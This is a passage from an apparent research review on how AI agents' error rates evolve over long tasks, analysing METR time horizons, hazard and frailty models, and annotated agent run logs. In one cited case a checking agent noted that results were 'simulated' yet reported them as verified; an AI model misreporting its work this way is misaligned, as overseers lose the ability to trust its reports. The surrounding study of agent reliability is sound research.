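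These results rule out a single error rate for each step, because both figures describe the same calculations by the same model after an equally clean history. A first-error hazard λ_19 for "step 19" is therefore incomplete unless the task is also specified. For any one task length, multiplying the chances of avoiding a first error at each step still gives the exact chance of an error-free run. But hazards measured on short tasks cannot simply be used in the formula for a long one, because that would assume that the first steps of a long task are exactly as hard as the same steps in a short task (the prefix assumption).

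The error this causes can be large. In the first experiment, 87% of runs completed 24 steps correctly. Treating a 48-step task as two such stretches predicts that 0.87², or about 76%, of runs would be correct, but Zhao's statistics imply that at most 22% were. Harder early steps account for only part of the shortfall, since 72% of the long runs were still correct at step 24 and most of the loss came after that.

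However, the later calculations are not harder in themselves. Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct intermediate result. The chance of a first error in each block of six steps was between 1.4% and 4.6%, similar to the rates in the original 24-step task. The restart shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment does not show which change helped.

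Another experiment separated the length of the lists from the number of steps requested. In one condition, the model received 48 entries in each list but had to report only the first 24 results, which required an added sentence in the prompt. Zhao then repeated the comparison on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using lengths of 48 and 96 because that model was almost perfect on the first 24 steps of a 48-step task. The table shows the drop in success on the shared steps, in percentage points.

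| Source of the loss | Qwen3-8B, 24 to 48 steps | gpt-oss-20b, 48 to 96 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More steps requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Added sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists account for most of the loss on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. In this experiment, requesting more steps had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B but substantially reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy. Some of gpt-oss-20b's loss arose because 69 of its 800 long runs gave no readable answer and were counted as failures. Even if all 69 had been right on the shared steps, its total loss would be at least 22.8 points.

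The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far less than the filler that Du and colleagues used, so raw context length is an unlikely explanation. Reduced effort does not explain the errors well either, because the model wrote more text per requested step in the longer task, 195 tokens instead of 144. It may have had more trouble finding the right entry in a longer list, or its longer reasoning may have caused the errors. Zhao's experiments do not separate the two.

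The effect occurs even when steps don't depend on each other. When Zhao replaced the chain with separate calculations that needed neither earlier results nor list entries, doubling their number still lowered success on the first 24 by 3.6 points. The amount of text per step also fell slightly, as Li and colleagues' account would predict.

The chain task comes from Raju and Netrapalli, and Zhao's result confirms that their accuracy curve need not describe a single run. But the evidence is limited to two open models and one type of artificial task, in which the whole input is visible from the start. An agent repairing software discovers much of its work along the way. A longer task might not make its early steps harder if the agent does not yet know how long the task will be.

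### Shorter contexts and lost information

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared the effects of the number of steps and the length of the context on a wider set of models. The nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, were all small or old by late 2026. In three of the four tasks, the model had to track a series of updates to account balances, a variable or a piece of text. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool to discover each link.

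Mittal ran the three update tasks in three arrangements, with the same operations in each. In the natural arrangement, instructions arrived one per turn and the whole conversation stayed in context. In the compressed arrangement, the context held only recent turns and a carried-over state. In the padded arrangement, all the instructions arrived in a single message. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 in the natural arrangement, 0.50 in the compressed one and 0.67 in the padded one.

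Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline, and warns that shortening the context is likely to backfire. But the compressed arrangement also removed information, and Mittal suggests that models did worse because they lost the record of their own earlier reasoning. That loss could hide a benefit from the shorter context.

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly condensed the history of agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, usually keeping the context below 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. Accuracy fell little or not at all on tasks that included software repair, web research and customer service. These were stronger models, and a context of that size can hold much more than a few recent turns. Still, condensing did not generally improve accuracy. Either long contexts caused few errors on these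 tasks, or condensing caused about as many errors by losing useful information as it prevented by reducing confusion.

Mittal also reports that the average accuracy of individual steps fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. The average includes steps after an error, so it does not measure the hazard of a first error. In these tasks a wrong balance or variable makes later values wrong too, and Mittal notes that models rarely recovered. Step accuracy would therefore fall even if the chance of a first mistake stayed the same at every step.

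If every run had the same constant hazard and no model ever recovered, an accuracy of 58% in the first third would imply less than 10% in the last. The actual fall is smaller, probably because the average includes weak models that fail almost at once and strong ones that rarely fail, and the accuracy of both stays nearly constant through the run.

The paper's projections have a different problem. Mittal says the expected success rates come from raising the mean per-step reliability of 0.61 to the power of the number of steps, but that calculation gives different rates.

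| Steps | Mittal's projected success | 0.61 to the power of the number of steps | Constant reliability needed for Mittal's projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 42% | 1.9% | 89.7% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% | 93.4% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.005% | 94.6% |
| 30 | 30% | 0.00004% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 24% | practically zero | 98.6% |

No other constant reliability would produce all five projections either. The required reliability rises with length, whereas it would fall if the hazard grew during a run. Averaging separate projections for each model and task could produce such numbers, because the most reliable combinations would dominate the average at long lengths. In any case, the projections do not follow from the stated rate and give no reliable estimate of how agents perform over 100 steps.

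The tool-calling results are more informative. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run with 2 or 4 links, in 87% of runs with 8 and in 13% with 16. A constant per-link error rate that gives 87% at 8 links would give about 76% at 16. The much sharper drop is consistent with an error rate that rises during a run, but also with every link being harder in a longer chain. Zhao's experiments show that the second explanation is a real possibility. Testing it would require comparing the same early links in chains of different lengths.

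The studies that attribute errors to the number of steps agree less than their conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues measured whether the entire answer was right, so extra items lower the score even if the error rate per item stays constant. Mittal shortened the context in a way that also discarded information. The studies by Zhao and by Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the work itself becomes less reliable, because both compared the same pieces of work in shorter and longer tasks. Du and colleagues isolated the effect of text length most cleanly, but found large effects mostly in small models.

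For fault tolerance, whether the effect levels off matters more than its size at any one length. Zhao found that lengthening the chain from 24 to 36 steps lowered success on the first 24 steps by 9.4 percentage points. Lengthening it again to 48 steps lowered success by another 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 7.2. A smaller second drop would be consistent with an error rate that levels off, but tasks this short cannot show what happens over thousands of steps.

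A fixed limit on the context would at least stop it from growing with the run. Belcak and colleagues report that performance on long software tasks did not collapse even when each context contained at most one action. Such an agent depends on what it passes from one context to the next, and a false value there could persist, as the false count did in Serval's ledger.

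## What success rates on longer tasks reveal about the error rate

In most of the controlled experiments, models did worse as the work got longer. Statistics on how often agents complete realistic tasks seem to show the opposite. When researchers plotted success against task length and treated the plot as a survival curve, the chance of failing appeared to decline as a task went on. If that were true within single runs, the limit on error rates that fault-tolerance proofs require would be easiest to meet late in a run.

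### METR's time horizon

The statistics come mainly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. METR publishes its estimates on the web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. With t as the human time and h as the horizon, the predicted success rate is

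S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls with length. With β = 1, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved almost all of METR's tasks and few very long ones remained to test it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

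In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that needs judgment.

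The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

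A horizon does not measure per-step errors, for two reasons. It is expressed in human time, and agents often need fewer actions than people do. An agent can also make a mistake, repair it and still succeed, so the curve reflects only failures that the agent never repairs. Below, "hazard" means the chance of such a failure per unit of human time, given that the run has not already failed.

### From a half-life to a declining hazard

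In an essay that Forethought published in May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that this hazard is constant. An agent would then fail at random, like a radioactive atom decaying, and its success rate would be

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Ord's explanation applies the constant-rate model to minutes of human work instead of steps. The 50% horizon h then becomes a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

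The constant-hazard model has only one free parameter, and Ord judged that it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best language model, METR had estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Under a constant hazard, the horizon shrinks sharply when higher reliability is required. The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, which would be 51 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

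Human success rates did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, which would imply a rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that the curve averages over people of different ability, and that such an average declines more slowly than an exponential even if each person has a constant hazard.

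In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The Weibull curve comes from the study of lifetimes and has the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1), so the shape κ determines how it changes with t. When κ = 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. When κ = 2, it doubles whenever t doubles, as for a machine part that wears out. When κ = 0.6, it falls by 24% each time t doubles, as for a product whose defects show up early.

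Zhao summarises Hamilton's estimates of the shape parameter as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows what different values imply for agents with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

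Ord accepted the result in February 2026 because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He concluded that hazards "systematically decline as the task goes on". He gave little weight to the better fit alone, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Most values of κ were close to 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved over the years. Better models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but its shape stayed the same.

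The change matters most at high success rates. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 99% horizon is about 10 minutes under a constant hazard and 37 seconds under a Weibull with κ = 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded from this that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

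All of these fits treat success rates on different tasks as if they were measurements of one run at successive times. In METR's data, each task has a single length and each run contributes only its final result, so the success rate at ten hours comes from different tasks than the rate at one hour. Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty.

Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are hard and half are easy. An agent fails hard tasks at a constant 0.5 per hour and easy ones at a constant 0.05 per hour. The pooled success rate is the average of the two exponential curves:

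S(t) = ½e^(−0.5t) + ½e^(−0.05t)

The pooled hazard weights each rate by its share of the successes that remain:

| Task length | Pooled success rate | Share of successes that are easy tasks | Pooled hazard per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 hours | 100% | 50% | 0.275 |
| 1 hour | 78% | 61% | 0.225 |
| 2 hours | 64% | 71% | 0.180 |
| 5 hours | 43% | 90% | 0.093 |
| 10 hours | 31% | 99% | 0.055 |

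The pooled hazard falls by four-fifths even though each task's hazard stays constant. By ten hours, nearly all the hard tasks have ended in failure, so the successes are almost entirely easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the points at 1 and 10 hours has a shape parameter of 0.67, close to the values that Ord found persuasive.

In survival statistics, an unobserved difference of this kind is called frailty. Here the frailty is a task's difficulty, which multiplies the hazard by the same factor in every run of that task. Demographers have known about the effects of frailty for decades. Ord had suggested a similar explanation for the human data, based on differences between people rather than tasks.

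METR's results show that success rates vary a great deal among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had given it an even chance, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of tasks. Repeating the whole attempt or taking a vote among attempts doesn't help an agent that fails a task every time.

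Difficulty for a model also rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. It therefore increases much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. It seems more likely that METR's 30-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for models as its 2-minute ones than that agents hardly ever fail between the second and thirtieth minute of a task, as a survival reading would imply.

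### What the curve rules out

Zhao worked out how much the pooled curve can reveal. In Zhao's model, the chance of success on task i, which takes a human t_i, is

p_i = exp(−Z_i (t_i/s)^k)

where Z_i is the task's frailty and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. The model assumes that difficult and easy tasks occur in the same proportions at every length. If k = 1, doubling the length of a task with a 90% success rate lowers the rate to 81%. With k = 2 it falls to 66%, and with k = 0.6 to 85%.

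Averaging over tasks of different difficulty can only make the pooled curve flatter than the individual ones, so the pooled shape sets a lower limit on k but no upper limit. If a Weibull fit gives κ = 0.6, then k is at least 0.6. Depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty, the hazard on every task could be declining (k = 0.6), constant (k = 1) or steeply rising (k = 2). The same holds for METR's curve, with β as the lower limit, so measuring the curve more precisely would not determine k.

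The curve could rule out a constant or declining hazard only if β were above 1, which happens when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at that threshold, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Zhao estimates GPT-5's β at 1.11 on METR's older collection of tasks and 0.79 on the newer one. Since the model was the same, the difference presumably comes mostly from the tasks, the evaluation set-up or chance.

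### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs provide information that the curve lacks, because two runs of the same task share its difficulty. If a task has success probability p, two independent runs both succeed with probability

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k)

Doubling the exponent has the same effect as making the task longer by a factor of 2^(1/k). Averaged over all tasks, the chance that both runs succeed is therefore

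S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) t)

With a constant hazard, the probability that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the probability that a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. This holds in the mixture of hard and easy tasks, where two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed in 64% of cases, the same as the single-run success rate at two hours. If k were 2, a single run of a 1.4-hour task would succeed as often as the pair, and if k were 0.5, a single run of a four-hour task would.

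Frequent agreement between runs on the same task suggests a larger k, because it means that tasks differ greatly in difficulty. These differences flatten the pooled curve, so the individual curves must be steeper to produce the pooled curve that METR observed. In the extreme case, a model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and two runs both succeed exactly as often as one does. Each task would then go from certain success to certain failure at some length, which is the limit of an infinitely large k. METR's runs do tend to agree. Zhao cites Fithian's finding that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

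Inferring the direction of the hazard does not require the Weibull formula. If the average hazard up to a given point never increases within a task, the matching single run must be at least twice as long. A shorter match is therefore evidence against a constant or steadily declining hazard. This inference still assumes that runs are independent given the task and that the mix of difficulties does not change with length.

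### The missing early steps

Even a perfectly measured k describes a single run only if a task's early steps are equally hard whatever the task's length, which is called the prefix assumption. Zhao proved that if the final results are compatible with this assumption, it is impossible to tell from them whether the assumption is violated.

If success falls with task length, a single declining survival curve can always fit the final success rates, whatever happened during the runs, by treating every short task as the beginning of a longer one. For example, if an agent completes a task half the time, its failure hazards over the whole run add up to about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, but the success rate does not show whether those hazards came early or late.

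A harder start to long tasks can also look like a rising hazard. Suppose that the total hazard accumulated by step s of a task of length c is proportional to

s^k × c^η

The first factor describes progress within a run, and the second makes every step harder in a longer task. Final results give the total only at the last step, where s equals c, so it is proportional to c^(k+η). With k = 1 and η = 0.5, the hazard is constant within each run, but even a perfect analysis of final results would give a shape of 1.5.

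Zhao's experiments with nested arithmetic tasks show that this danger is real, because the same early steps went wrong more often in longer tasks. In one experiment, the repeated-run method gave a shape of 5.2 from final results and 3.6 from checkpoints within runs. Both values indicate a rising hazard on that task, but Zhao advises against using the difference between them to measure the length effect.

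Final results can contradict the prefix assumption in a few cases, such as when agents succeed more often on longer versions of a task than on shorter ones. Benchmarks that already repeat runs could test the assumption directly with little extra work, by including tasks of different lengths that begin the same way and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

### METR's runs analysed again

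Zhao applied the repeated-run method to both sets of results METR has released. The older set covers 170 tasks and the newer set covers 228, with 155 in common, so the newer set is not an independent replication. Zhao estimated 1/k, which is above 1 when the hazard declines and below 1 when it rises.

There was no support for a declining hazard. In 626 combinations of model and analysis method, no 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above one. Zhao calls this a failure to detect a decline and does not claim to have disproved one.

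For leading models, which Zhao defined as those with a horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below one. GPT-5.2's pooled curve has a β of 0.67, which means a declining hazard on a survival reading, but its repeated runs give a k of about 2.2, with an interval from just above 1 to 5. The table counts the leading models whose intervals lay entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard.

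| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks and all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Every task weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of up to 4 hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimates | 0 of 6 |

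The second row compares runs that started in different batches, because runs in the same batch can fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server problem. Shared failures would raise agreement between runs and make the hazard appear to rise. The comparison removes this effect unless the cause affects every batch. All five models in the older release passed this check, but the newer release had enough data to check only five of its ten models.

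The last two rows are more damaging to the result, which disappears in the newer release when the analysis uses only tasks that METR timed with people or only tasks with estimated times. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also moved. Across all eligible models, the median 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks (a shape of about 1.5), 0.78 with measured times (about 1.3) and 0.98 with estimated times (about 1.0), although the last figure covers fewer models.

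Pooling two kinds of tasks may create part of the apparent rise in the hazard. Cotra notes that METR's long tasks more often have estimated human times. If those estimates tend to be too low, or if such tasks are harder for their length, the pooled success rate will fall too quickly with task length. Zhao lists the mix of tasks and errors in human times as possible explanations but could not confirm either. Random errors in the times would instead hide a rising hazard.

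Two other analyses of repeated runs agree with Zhao's main estimate, though they use much of the same data. An anonymous paper under review, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, estimated the distribution of task difficulty without assuming a particular formula for it. According to Zhao, it also found shapes above one after correcting for difficulty, and acknowledged that such data cannot be used to check whether difficulty changes with length. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao also reports, measured how much the horizon shrinks if four runs must all succeed. It shrank by an average factor of 2.33 in the older release and 2.39 in the newer one, compared with 4 under a constant hazard. In Zhao's model, those factors correspond to a k of about 1.6.

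At most, these results support the claim that, among tasks of equal frailty, the chance of success falls faster with human time than a constant hazard predicts, at least for some models and some selections of tasks. An agent whose errors compound during a run would produce this pattern, but so would an agent whose error rate is constant within each run, if tasks that take people longer were harder from the first step. The difference matters for fault tolerance because an error rate that rises during a run may eventually cross any threshold, while a constant one may be too high for some tasks from the beginning but need not rise any further.

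### Faster decay and correlated errors

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, drew a stronger conclusion from success rates. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks fell into four equal groups by estimated human time: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) and very long (over 2 hours). They collected 23,392 runs, using three attempts per task and two ways of organising the agent. In the standard arrangement, the average success rate was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones.

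The paper reports that success declines faster than independent errors would allow, and infers that errors at different steps are positively correlated. Its baseline treats a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task as four. Mistral Nemo, for example, succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks, which predicts 28.6% on medium ones, and it managed only 12.1%. The same calculation for long tasks gives a different picture:

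| Model | Success on short tasks | Predicted on long tasks | Actual on long tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 82% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 30% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31% | 37% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% | 12% |
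| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2% |

Eight of the ten models did better than the baseline on long tasks, so the paper's figures for those tasks mostly contradict its claim. On medium tasks, six models fell below the baseline, one by a fraction of a point. These success rates, read as a survival curve, would show a hazard that is high at first and then declines, as Ord saw in METR's data. Differences in task difficulty could again produce that pattern.

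The baseline is unreliable because human time is a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. Typical successful software runs took 4 to 6 steps on a short task and 15 to 25 on a long one, which fits the assumed factor of four. But document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes could need only 4 to 8 tool calls. The average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

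A decline faster than the baseline would still not be evidence of positive correlation, which makes an error-free run more likely at a fixed average error rate. Khanal and colleagues argue the opposite in an appendix, where they give an upper bound on the chance that all T steps succeed:

exp(−εT − ρε²T(T−1)/2)

Here ε is the error rate per step and ρε² is the covariance between errors at two different steps. The bound is wrong, as a simple example shows. If one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the rest have no errors, the chance of a clean 100-step run is 99%, but the formula gives less than 10^−21.

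Their informal explanation is that an agent persists in a mistake instead of recovering from it. But the baseline assumes that any error is fatal, and under that assumption neither persistence nor self-conditioning can lower the success rate. The rate can fall below the baseline only if a first fatal error is more likely in longer tasks than the short tasks imply. The researchers also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens or kept repeating the same call, which may have contributed to the shortfall.

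The paper also compares how much success varies from task to task. For the strongest models, this variance was about two and a half times as large on the two longer groups of tasks as on the two shorter ones, while for the weakest it was smaller on the longer groups. Khanal and colleagues interpret the increase as a mark of capability, but most of the increase follows from the success rates alone, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1−p), which is largest at 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% to 83.2%, which alone would multiply the variance by 2.4, close to the reported factor of 2.6. The comparison therefore provides little information about how errors arise within a run.

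Khanal and colleagues report one result about when in a run agents fail. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the agent had completed the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, and DeepSeek V3's share rose from 2% to 11%. They cite this as further evidence of correlated errors, but it fits better with long tasks being harder from the start, which would violate the prefix assumption. The rise may also be due to their dividing every task into three to six subtasks whatever its length, since the first subtask of a very long task then probably takes more work. Comparing failures over the same number of actions would help to distinguish these two explanations.

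## Errors, recovery and drift in recorded agent runs

Researchers have annotated thousands of logs that record every action of agents repairing software or working in a computer terminal. Unlike most laboratory tasks, these runs involve realistic tools and unplanned mistakes. But they were not controlled experiments, so when one error follows another, the difficulty of the task may explain both.

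### Errors that follow errors

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo attempt 2,294 software repairs. An automatic check rejected any edit that introduced a serious syntax error. Attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time. The success rate dropped to 57.2% after one rejected edit and fell further as failures accumulated.

This drop is consistent with self-conditioning, but it could also occur if some edits were impossible for the model. The two figures imply that about 22% of edits failed at the first try. If the model could never get 9.5% of edits right, and a failure had no effect on its chances with the rest, the impossible edits would make up 43% of the first failures. Only the other 57% would end in success.

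The check kept rejected edits out of the file, so the main possible explanations are the difficulty of the edit and the failure text left in the context. The same agent solved 18% of a smaller set of tasks when it saw only its five latest observations and 15% when it saw its full history. These two settings differ in context length as well as in the number of old errors in the context.

Differences in task difficulty can also mislead researchers who try to predict which runs will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attempted two repairs ten times each and succeeded nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that scores each run only by its task's failure rate ranks a failed run above a successful one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. It gives two runs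 of the same task the same score, so it cannot distinguish a failed run from a successful one within a task. In 80,036 SWE-agent runs, a predictor of this kind scored 94.5% overall and 50% within a task.

Within a task, predictors based on features of the run, such as error messages and repetition, scored only slightly above chance. They reached 51.7% after two turns, 54.3% after five and 65.3% after twenty. In 67,074 runs of another agent, they stayed at about 50% through the first twenty turns. Early mistakes may therefore have little effect on the outcome, or they may leave few visible traces. Studies based on close reading of whole runs favour the second explanation.

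### Where failed runs go wrong

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of failures, the error that led to the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of all 95 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to check results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

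Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying. No response completely removed the faulty belief or data, though four removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind the mistake, so the same loop returned in another form.

That result partly reflects the choice of runs. All 95 had failed, and a run in which the agent fully repaired its error would often have succeeded and so been left out of the study. A language model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues report no measure of its agreement with human annotators following the same instructions. They did compare its answers with human labels of the decisive mistake in the Who&When runs. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs compared, and later than the human label in only 11.

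Some failures in such collections are unrelated to the agents' errors. The model provider's content filter crashed 26 of the 58 runs by one system in Who&When. In 25 of those, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 successful and failed runs across 89 terminal tasks and seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then read each run and settled every label. The table shows when the stages of failure occurred in the 1,184 failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps.

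| Stage | Median step |
| --- | --- |
| The error that decided the outcome | 7 |
| The point after which the agent never recovered | about 12 |
| The first visible sign of failure | about 16 |

In one of these runs, a command to enter a project's folder failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent took the lack of output to mean that the command had worked, and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23. In 58% of the failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it.

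The median decisive error could come as early as step 7 even if the hazard of such an error did not fall as a run continued. If every run had 27 steps and a constant 4% chance of a decisive error at each, 67% of runs would fail, close to the observed 66%, and half of the decisive errors would come by step 10. Differences in task difficulty could explain why the observed median is slightly earlier, because runs on hard tasks tend to fail first. These differences could also hide a hazard that rises within each task, as they can in statistics of task success.

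Errors look even earlier when their position is given as a share of the run, because a failed agent often keeps working, which makes the run longer. In 82% of failed runs, the agent continued for some time after the point of no return, and some of these agents spent 20 or more steps fixing the wrong problem.

### What happens after a mistake

Rahman and colleagues had labels for every step of their software and terminal runs, so they could measure how long errors persist. A step counts as wrong if the agent commits to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that leads away from a solution. The last row of the table follows from the first two if the error rate is steady.

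| | Software repair | Terminal tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Error rate after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Implied average error rate | 4.8% | 11.2% |

Differences between runs alone could again produce these figures. The first column would be the same if about one software run in eight got 40% of its steps wrong, with each error independent of the others, and the remaining runs made no errors. Real runs are not so sharply divided, but a milder mixture could account for part of the gap. Experiments with planted errors found a causal effect in agents, but it was much smaller than natural runs suggest.

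Many errors resulted from a fault several steps earlier. Language models classified each error as new or the result of an earlier one, and the share of new errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. If the chance of an error depended only on the previous step, the error rate would reach its average within about five steps and stay there. Dependence on earlier steps could keep it rising for longer.

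The average error rates are below the 1/6 threshold of von Neumann's majority gate, but the rates after a wrong step are far above it. For the terminal tasks, a theorem that requires an upper bound on the error rate conditional on the run's history would need a bound of at least 58%, unless something removed the error or its effects before the next step.

Agents often fail to recover from their own errors. Rahman and colleagues found that only 30.5% of runs with a mistake went on to solve the task. Zhao and colleagues report that 71% of successful runs, or about 433, had recovered from at least one error. All 1,184 failed runs also contained an error, so agents recovered in about 27% of all runs with errors. The two studies roughly agree, although both drew mainly on the same terminal benchmark.

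The environment strongly affects whether agents recover from their mistakes. In software repair, agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to failing tests and error messages, which exposed mistakes the agents had missed in their reasoning. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of them, because the environment gave them less help in finding and confirming a repair.

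Zhao and colleagues put more weight on how agents respond. Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often, in 74% and 72% of cases. But agents acted on at least one signal before the point of no return in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because agents in the failed runs had little time to respond. The median time between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step.

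The models in that study date from 2025 and solved between 19% and 45% of the tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. Rahman and colleagues report an average of 81.8% for a later agent on a version of the same benchmark. Current agents may also recover from errors more often.

### Comparing runs of the same task

Comparing runs of the same model on the same task removes the influence of task difficulty. Lee (2026) did this in *Capable but Unreliable* with Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using applications such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. Of 2,286 combinations of model and task, 65% failed every time and 12.5% succeeded every time. Lee analysed the other 515, which had mixed results.

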